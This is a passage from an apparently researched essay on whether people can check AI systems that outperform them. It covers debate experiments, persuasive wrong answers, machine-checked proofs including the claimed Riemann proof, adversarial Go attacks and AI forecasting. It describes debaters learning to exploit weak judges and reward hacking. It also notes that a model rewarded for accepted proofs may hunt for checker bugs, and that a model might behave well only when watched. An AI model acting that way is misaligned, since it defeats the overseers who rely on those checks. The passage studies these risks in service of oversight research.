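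When only the debaters can read the story, they automatically know more than the judge. She starts out guessing and learns something from every genuine quotation. Parrish's judges could look at the story for a minute or more, so they had less to learn from the debaters. On a question of general knowledge, the judge may know as much as the debaters, and a debate then exposes her to arguments for a false answer without giving her new facts. A judge who is far weaker than the debaters may be unable to follow their arguments.

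Carro and her co-authors think debate may therefore work best when the gap in ability is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in their experiments. If they are right, debate may work with a moderately better adviser but fail with a vastly better one, and experiments with today's judges and models would not reveal this.

In another 2025 project, which Elasky and his co-authors describe briefly, Engels and colleagues studied four games in which a weaker system tries to oversee a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and war games. At a given difference in Elo rating (the system that ranks chess players by their results), the overseer had the best chance in debate. But in all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

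### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges of the story debates had no prior opinion about the story, whereas patients often have one about their illness, and voters about climate policy. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on controversial claims, with people and AI models as judges, and sorted the judges by whether they began with the mainstream view or a sceptical one. Carro and her co-authors report that debate did better than a single adviser in this study too.

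Their own study, from October 2026, is the largest recent one with human judges. They recruited 507 people online and used ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Judges in one group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. About half of the judges in each group started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

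Judges who read a debate went from 41% correct to 58%, while judges with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. Carro and her co-authors conclude that debate corrects people's beliefs and that a single adviser does not. The evidence that debate corrects beliefs is fairly good, because a 17-point rise within one group would rarely happen by chance.

The comparison between the groups is much weaker evidence. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, and the debate group happened to start ten points lower. After the sessions, the groups were nine points apart, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Lay judges who had the debates to guide them were right 58% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

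Two results suggest how such judges could do better. Judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, against 61% for everyone in the sample used for this analysis, so a judge's uncertainty was worth taking seriously. Combining several people's judgments in a confidence-weighted vote also raised accuracy, from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Group discussion did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved.

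AI models gained less from the debates. Most were already highly accurate without them, probably because the facts were in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after reading the debates, which could be chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. Its debaters were far more capable, so this fits the suggestion that a very large gap in capability between debaters and judge does harm.

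Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Carro and her co-authors told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to believe the truth and others to believe a falsehood, then let them discuss the question. In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 18% of the time. Majorities won because of their numbers, not because they were right. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so the problem seems to come partly from using copies, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

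*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can verify, instead of each trying to persuade the judge. This requires that such a point exist, and one is easier to find for a question about a story than for a surgeon's judgement about a shadow.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

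Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the training rewards answers that sound true. Michael and his colleagues designed their single adviser, who gains by convincing the judge whether or not he is right, as a worst case of this problem. Students playing this adviser dishonestly fooled judges 40% of the time, even though the judges could ask as many questions as they liked.

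Other experiments also found that people could be convinced without being right. In Carro's study, the single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate. In Parrish's second experiment, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong than those who did not, unless the researchers gave them a strong reason to abstain. Bowman and his colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model stated them plausibly and the participants knew too little to object. They also cite an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which simple explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much, so the person and the system together were less accurate.

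Training against a judge can make this worse, because rewarding a system for winning also rewards it for exploiting the judge's blind spots, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and her co-authors mention two experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, and the debaters got better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained by debate did less reward hacking than models trained the usual way, on another model's ratings. That is, they less often scored well without doing what the trainers wanted. An opponent therefore seems to make it harder, but not impossible, to win by tricks.

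Chatbots can also convince people by showing their reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. The steps help the model get more answers right, but several studies have found that they do not always reflect how it reached its answer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displayed reasoning such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" can lead people to defer to a system for bad reasons. Such text looks like the product of a mind, so readers find it natural to treat the system as something that could judge a question for them. Whether they do defer depends on also believing that this mind is better than their own. Lack and his co-authors point out that people have minds, yet nobody would ask just any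 person to work out the dose of a drug. The belief that the machine is superior has other sources, including a long-standing assumption that computers are precise and objective.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and its authors say that displayed reasoning does not always increase deference. The studies they cite give the argument some support. In one, some clinicians who read AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". In others, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to a system's advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

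With a superhuman system, the clinicians' response would usually be correct, because the system would usually know something they did not. But an explanation can produce the same response when it is nonsense, and that should worry us. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is right on 80 of 100 questions and that users accept 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If showing the system's reasoning raises acceptance to 80%, they accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Users who would have done badly on their own are better off, but the reasoning has not helped them tell which answers are wrong.

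Displayed reasoning helped Bowman's participants more. When they asked the model for its steps, they often caught a mistake, and one successful strategy was to correct it and let the model continue. The questions came from exams, so an attentive layperson could follow much of the working. Lack and his co-authors describe a study by Xu and colleagues that fits this, in which laypeople who read explanations of skin diagnoses tended to follow wrong AI advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

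So the recommendation that designers and teachers discourage people from asking a model for its reasons seems too broad. The steps in its reasoning are useful to a reader who can check them. But when a system is better than every expert, there may be no one who can check its steps, and they could then do little except persuade.

People also check less in ordinary life than in a laboratory. Bowman's participants were paid by the hour, saw their mistakes at once and looked up the model's quotations. Lack and his co-authors cite a study of Google's AI-written summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through to the sources.

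### The answer key, the gap and the lies

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, or thought they did, but some of those answers were wrong. Michael and his colleagues traced 13% of the mistakes in their human debates to a bad question or a clearly wrong answer in the key. No outside expert verified the statements in Carro's study. The researchers could discover errors in their answers only because people could reread the story or look up the facts.

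Cotra expected the methods to keep working when experts can no longer check the answers. She argued that if a method helps laypeople of different abilities match experts on many kinds of task, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is plausible for a small step, since nothing special happens to the model when it passes them. But the four games suggest that oversight gets less reliable as the gap widens, so success with a model slightly better than experts is weak evidence about much more capable systems. The questions that nobody can mark may also differ from the ones in the experiments, a problem that arises too when testers extrapolate from a system's record.

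In most of these experiments, the debater's advantage over the judge was half an hour spent reading a story. The judge could understand every passage the debater quoted, and a single sentence could settle the question. A surgeon's advantage over a patient, or a superhuman system's over the surgeon, consists mostly of skill and concepts that quotations can't convey. The gap in Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics was closer to this, and dishonest debaters could hide their mistakes. Carro and her co-authors instead measured the gap by the models' scores on standard tests. They concede that it was narrow for the strongest AI judges, and that their questions required knowledge of a subject but not long reasoning.

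The debaters argued the sides that researchers had assigned them and were not trying to deceive anyone for reasons of their own. The judges also knew that one side was false. Carro and her co-authors had to instruct their debaters to keep to their assigned sides, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started agreeing with each other. A system with its own reasons to deceive might, like the overeager surgeon, behave well only where people could check. Cotra raised a version of this concern, that a model might appear helpful while its trainers were watching, and admitted that her proposal did not address it well.

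Researchers could deliberately build such a model for a sandwiching experiment and hide its aims from the judges, but a capable system might recognise the test, as it might with planted faults.

More skill would help both honest and dishonest debaters, and experiments with students and today's models cannot show which it would help more. Michael and his colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, which a more capable one might have used. They also warn that dishonest debaters may have winning strategies that the student debaters never discovered.

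## Proofs checked by machine before anyone understood them

Interactive proofs let a weak verifier test a much stronger prover, but only on an exactly stated question, which mathematicians can often provide. In November 2026 they had to decide whether to accept a proof that an AI system had largely found and that no human could follow. They had some practice, because for fifty years people had been producing proofs that others could not check.

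### Proofs that defeated their referees

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and using a computer to check them. Nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that it belonged in a proof. A proof checker later tested every step, including the computer's, which left little to dispute. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates this formal verification to 2005.

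Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved Kepler's conjecture that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and then said they were 99% sure that it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. They had found no error but could not vouch for every step. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof for a machine to check. The check was finished in August 2014 and confirmed the result.

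The dispute over the abc conjecture has gone worse. The conjecture says, roughly, that if two whole numbers with no common factor are both built from high powers of small primes, their sum almost never is. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in 2012, in four papers totaling some 500 pages, much of it in concepts he had invented. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two prominent number theorists, spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one key step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists elsewhere continued to treat the conjecture as unproved.

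Goldman's layperson would get little help here. Both sides have excellent credentials, and she cannot follow the arguments. The critics are more numerous, but many have not worked through the papers and are relying on Scholze and Stix. A formal version of the disputed step would help, because a proof checker would either accept it or not. Mochizuki's defenders would have to write it, since his critics think the step cannot be filled in.

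In 2020 Scholze asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether one of his proofs could be written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof was so complicated that Scholze was not certain it was correct, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, and nobody else knew the area well enough to verify it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Half a year later, Scholze learned that he was right. Buzzard had taken up Lean because he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details, as he recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

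### What Lean checks

In Lean, a statement works like a specification and a proof is a program that meets it. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Giving it a proof of C instead produces an error. A long proof combines a very large number of such pieces, and checking it means checking that each one proves what is needed where the author used it.

Lean checks proofs in two layers, as Xataka explains. A large outer layer translates what a person or an AI system has written, shorthand included, into a minimal language. A small core called the kernel then checks the result step by step and should reject the proof if the outer layer has made a mistake. So people have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for programmers to read and to rewrite in other languages. Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in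 another.

Mathematicians share a library called Mathlib, which holds definitions and thousands of theorems that the kernel has accepted. Adding to it used to be slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks. AI systems have made this faster. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, Anthropic fully formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean around the start of September, and the result drew little attention.

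When AI systems write both the proof and the code, "it's checked in Lean" can mean several things. On 12 November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask of any such code, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Lean is very literal. If an author declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean makes 3 minus 5 equal 0, so a statement that uses subtraction may not mean what it seems to mean.
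2. Does the code compile? In other words, can Lean process all of it without an error? Anyone with a large enough computer can find out.
3. Does it prove that statement? An author can redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, assume an extra axiom, or leave a gap with a command that tells Lean to take a step for granted. A program named comparator compares the theorem proved with the one intended.
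4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three, but people who know the subject have to judge whether the statement means the right thing. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) records that in January 2026 a member examined the formal statement behind a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and thought it was wrong. If he was right, even a correct proof of that statement would not have solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

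Buzzard was right to ask about bugs. On 22 July 2026 the developers fixed a fault that a malicious program could have used to make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Another fault let through a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The same code also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main checker written outside the Lean project, according to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. The developers repaired the kernel within an hour of the report, but the episode shows that two separately written checkers can accept the same false proof.

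A hole in the kernel matters more when the author is an AI. Most mathematicians would never think to look for one, but training an AI system to get its proofs accepted rewards it for finding one, much as debaters learned to exploit a judge's blind spots. A superhuman system might be better at finding holes than the people who maintain the kernel. The defence is to run several different checkers and to keep the author's code away from them while they run.

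### Seventeen million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, a formula that takes in a number and returns another. He showed that the inputs for which it returns zero determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he conjectured that all the others lie on a single line. If so, the primes stray from the estimate as little as they can. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But there are infinitely many zeros, and one exception would refute the conjecture, so checking trillions of them cannot prove it.

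On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had worked with an unreleased version of the model from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He published a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof itself as an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

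The announcement looked poor by Goldman's tests. There was no argument to read, and the author said openly that he had not mastered large parts of the proof. He worked for the company whose product had found it, which had gone public the day before. His credentials were good, but credentials had misled people about this problem before. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the two most prestigious prizes in mathematics, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes a colleague calling it incorrect or "at best far from complete".

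People took Alpöge's word even for the size of his proof. He had written that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure, which nobody could check. On 23 November he said he had been joking and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support their work, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the announcement. Torres reports that two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, and that Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann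 Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export, a plain record of the proof with none of the author's programs in it. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

Others repeated the work. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical copy of the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof. No checker rejected the proof, though a few of the longest runs had not finished by 22 November, and Maier notes that Buzzard was waiting for one of them.

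Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the original release and the compact version himself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results:

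| | Original release | Compact version |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 November | 25 November |
| Lines of Lean | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Separate files (modules) | 175,187 | 794 |
| Rubinstein's checks finished | 21 November | 26 November |
| Checkers that accepted it in his runs | 2 | 6 |

The theorems in both versions rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein checked the original with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may look like a conflict of interest, but he published his scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks without Claude. Sutherland's separate runs gave the same result.

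The certificate of 21 November covers less than Alpöge claimed. His code contains five main theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe how primes are divided among groups, such as those that share a last digit. Of the primes up to a million, 19,617 end in 1, 19,665 in 3, 19,621 in 7 and 19,593 in 9. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives these counts and explains that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, the size of every group stays close to the same estimate, here about 19,657, however far one counts. As of 26 November the Lean groups had certified only the Riemann hypothesis, and their announcement did not mention the generalised one.

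That doesn't make the generalised result doubtful in the way an unchecked proof is. Rubinstein's checks covered all five theorems, and he explains on his page why each means what it should. Fewer people have vouched for the result only at the step that depends on human judgement, which is deciding whether the formal statement is the right one. Maier also cautions that mathematicians often use the name for wider families of functions than Alpöge treats.

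On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the company's code compiles but assumes three extra axioms, meant to be published theorems. Until somebody confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the kernel has shown only that the result follows from the axioms.

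### Who understands the proof

According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole proof two days after the announcement, not even Alpöge. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human yet understood it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was excited to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

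People have since begun to understand the proof. It derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. According to Root.cz's summary of Rubinstein's account, one of the proof's central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 must be 0. Mathematicians can learn a lot from knowing that such an object must be zero.

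The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide to the proof is 265 pages long and covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It reduces the problem to thirteen smaller claims stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. Two other projects have posted reconstructions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI systems did much of the writing and no independent person has reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which leaves out the technical detail to show the main mechanism, MeteoWeb reports. As of early December no journal had published a complete account that a person could read.

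The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. The institute's statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), accepts that somebody has found and formally verified a proof, and calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and maintains that the principles behind the rules still hold because they concern understanding as well as correctness.

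The institute can wait, since it wants to reward mathematics that people can build on. But thousands of published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they now hold without that assumption, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who only needs to know that a statement is true can do without the kind of reasons a patient might want before agreeing to treatment.

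### A proof that did not match and a proof that people wrote

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had made a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes problem, which is also on the Clay Institute's list. The question is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can reach a point where the equations break down, for instance because its speed becomes infinite. According to ENTER.CO, OpenAI spent 15 million dollars and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. The company released a written proof and an accompanying Lean proof.

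On 6 October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that the written argument and the Lean proof do not correspond, so a successful check in Lean may give readers no information about the written argument. Torres describes their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Suppose a student writes that 91 is not prime because it is odd. A program that translates her work into Lean looks for any way to prove that 91 is not prime, finds that 7 times 13 is 91, and produces a proof that passes the check. Her conclusion is true but her reason is wrong, and a reader who sees "verified in Lean" may believe both.

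If OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the right statement, the result stands even if the written version is wrong. Any errors in the written version would mislead people who study it to learn why fluids behave this way. Researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report summarised by Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Some of their scepticism also comes from critics' claims that the company relied on earlier researchers' work more than it admitted.

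Alpöge avoided the mismatch by publishing no written proof. But the problem returns in other people's reconstructions, because the kernel has checked the Lean code and not the 1,687 pages of English. A reader who learns the Riemann proof from such a document depends on the translators, and AI systems did much of the translating.

OpenAI released another 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for weeks. Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet put many of them through the tests for his last two questions. Somebody also has to read the statement that comes with each result. Hundreds of people know the Riemann hypothesis well enough to check one line against it, but the 377 statements come from many branches of mathematics, and nearly every one needs a different specialist. For some, there may be only a handful of people who would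 notice a mistake.

By contrast, people could read Alessandro Masullo's proof, but no proof checker had tested it. He had written a 940-page draft on the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with help from AI models. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

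Twelve referees could not finish checking the Kepler proof in four years, while readers with AI models found faults in 940 pages of advanced number theory within a day. The comparison is unfair, since the 940 pages were an unfinished draft and Masullo may have already known about some of the problems, but the speed is still striking. The readers' reports are also easy to use, because each one points to a place in the text that an expert can check. In the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth over checking research, this episode supports Christiano in one respect, because it shows that a capable AI system can make checking a long human argument much less work. It doesn't show whether a person could use a weaker model to find a flaw in a stronger model's argument, and the obfuscated debates give reason for caution about that.

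### What people still have to trust

In Hardwig's pattern of five scientists, one invented fact could undermine the conclusion without anyone noticing. A proof in Lean does not depend on its authors in this way. If Claude had invented one of the 819,000 lemmas, the kernel would have rejected it, whether the cause was dishonesty or a mistake. Nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge, or Anthropic to accept the Riemann hypothesis today.

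Mathematicians who accept a machine-checked proof that no one yet understands have to trust three other things. The checkers must have no fault that would let this proof through if it were wrong, which is easier to believe when six of them agree. The axioms must be sound, and mathematicians have relied on them for generations. The line of code that states the theorem must also express what Riemann meant.

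That line was there long before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of these functions to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function of *s* is 0 and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. The condition about 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there anyway. Anyone with a degree in mathematics can compare this statement with the one in a textbook.

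A reader also has to trust the definitions behind the line, such as Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. If that definition were wrong, the theorem would be about some other function. But people had already used these definitions to prove known results, including a theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, and wrong definitions would be unlikely to yield them. Maier describes how volunteers have since combined Alpöge's proof with earlier work in Lean to derive a classical statement about sums of divisors that is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

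Loeffler and Stoll's statement is easier to trust because they wrote it before there was a proof to fit it to. An AI company that writes its own statement has an interest in making it easier to prove, and even an honest author tends to read a statement as meaning what she intended. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) shows that users were already discussing in December 2025 how to prepare trusted files of open problems, so that anyone could test a claimed solution against them. This safeguard takes little work, and human experts can still provide it, because stating a hard problem correctly takes far less ability than solving it.

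The Riemann proof is a poor example for the argument from trust in human experts. It shows that people can be right to accept a superhuman result without understanding it, which is what the argument concludes, but they accept it because they have checked it by a method they understand very well. A patient who believes her surgeon has no comparable check. She is more like a mathematician faced with Mochizuki's papers, who has to decide which experts to believe.

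Hardly any other field could use this method, because it needs a question that can be stated exactly in a few lines and an answer that follows from agreed axioms by logic alone. Software comes closest, and Lean began as a tool for verifying it. Even there, the specification may leave something out. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list is in order, and a kernel would accept the proof. Somebody has to remember to add that the output must contain the same items as the input, even though the full specification for sorting is only two lines long.

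The patient's question about her operation has no such specification, and even if it had one, the answer would depend on measurements that may be wrong. Engineers could prove that the program in an infusion pump never delivers more than the dose a nurse has set. That proof would be useful, but it would not show whether the nurse had set the right dose.

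## Opaque systems already in use in games, science and medicine

When a proof checker cannot settle a question, people who rely on an opaque system have to judge it by its results. A game of Go gives an undisputed result within hours. A weather forecast can be checked within days, but a predicted protein shape may go untested by experiment for years. A patient who follows medical advice may never learn what would have happened if she had ignored it.

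### Games with a clear winner

KataGo, the strongest program for the board game Go that anyone could download at the time, played far better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. But it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

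The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo treats the group as safe until the attacker is one move from capturing it. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of games. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's track record was about as good as one can be, and it correctly showed that KataGo is superhuman against opponents who are trying to play well. It gave little evidence of how KataGo would do against opponents who build strange rings of stones, because hardly anyone had played that way. Duede raised the same worry about cases that are rare in testing and common in use, but in Go the rare cases turned up because somebody looked for them. A system that advises doctors could face the same problem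 if some patients gain from its mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair superhuman Go programs against the ring attack, which novice players can easily learn to answer. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | How the new attackers did |
|---|---|
| Add positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training, as its developer had done | One won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, and another won 56% against a later version with a bigger ring |
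| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | One won 81% of games, after less than 5% of the defender's computing |
| Build the program on a different kind of neural network | The ring attack still worked |

The repaired programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against, but they did not learn to defend against such attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never faces an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

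The program that exposed KataGo's flaw was much weaker than KataGo, which is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to check a superhuman system. However, the program had the advantages of unlimited access to KataGo's network during training and the rules of Go to determine whether it had won.

Chess provides evidence on whether people can learn from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the numbers inside its network for patterns that guided its choice of moves. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human chess and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then chose its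 move more often in new positions of the same kind.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It still supports Duede's hope that researchers can learn about opaque networks by experimenting on them. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already thrown out whatever was hard to teach.

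### Weather, checked every day

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has long predicted the weather by solving the equations of physics on a supercomputer. In February 2025 it began regularly running a neural network called AIFS alongside that system. AIFS learned from about four decades of past weather and contains no equations of physics that a forecaster could read.

The centre had run AIFS experimentally since 2023. Both systems predict the coming days from the same estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Afterwards, the centre compares each forecast with readings from weather stations and balloons, and with its own later estimate of the atmosphere's state at the forecast time. By 2025 AIFS was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

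People can check weather forecasts against what happens, as with the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, but they can do it every day. AIFS forecasts the whole globe several times a day, so it builds a long record within a year, though neighbouring places and days have similar weather and so are not fully independent tests. Forecasters can also compare its forecasts with those of the physical model, which doesn't share all of the network's faults. The two are not fully independent, because the centre uses the physical model to prepare both the network's training data and the starting conditions for each forecast.

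Even with such quick feedback, people have to choose the right score. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, bringing wind of 30 metres per second to that town and 10 to the other. A common score adds up the squares of the errors, so lower is better. A forecaster who names one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, for a score of 800, so he averages 400. A forecaster who predicts 20 in both towns is always wrong by 10 in each and scores 200. The second forecaster does better, though he never predicts a storm. Neural networks that learn to minimise squared error do something similar, and their forecasts look blurred several days ahead. The centre has since trained a version that produces many possible forecasts and avoids much of this blurring.

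The other weakness is in forecasting weather that has hardly ever happened. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models, though not AIFS, with the centre's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model made smaller errors at nearly every forecast range. The same year, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, then tested it on some of them, and it underestimated their strength. Forecasters can see such failures afterwards and keep the physical model running for those cases. They could not have learned of them from the average score, because record-breaking days are rare.

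### Proteins, checked now and then

The AlphaFold2 predictions in Ortmann's argument had already passed an unusually good test, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult and other scientists have run it every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequence of building blocks and send back a predicted shape, and assessors compare it with the laboratory's result without knowing which team made the prediction.

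In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's was nearly three times as large. Unlike in most exams for AI systems, nobody could have looked up the answers. The assessors did not need to know how AlphaFold2 worked to judge its predictions.

AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its designers trained it on proteins with known shapes to estimate how closely each part of a prediction would match the shape found by experiment. A score above 90 indicates high accuracy, and one below 50 often marks a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Lange argued that AI systems lack the self-doubt that lets people notice when an expert is unsure. AlphaFold2's scores are a useful substitute, and biologists can trust them to the extent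 that they have checked the scores against experiments.

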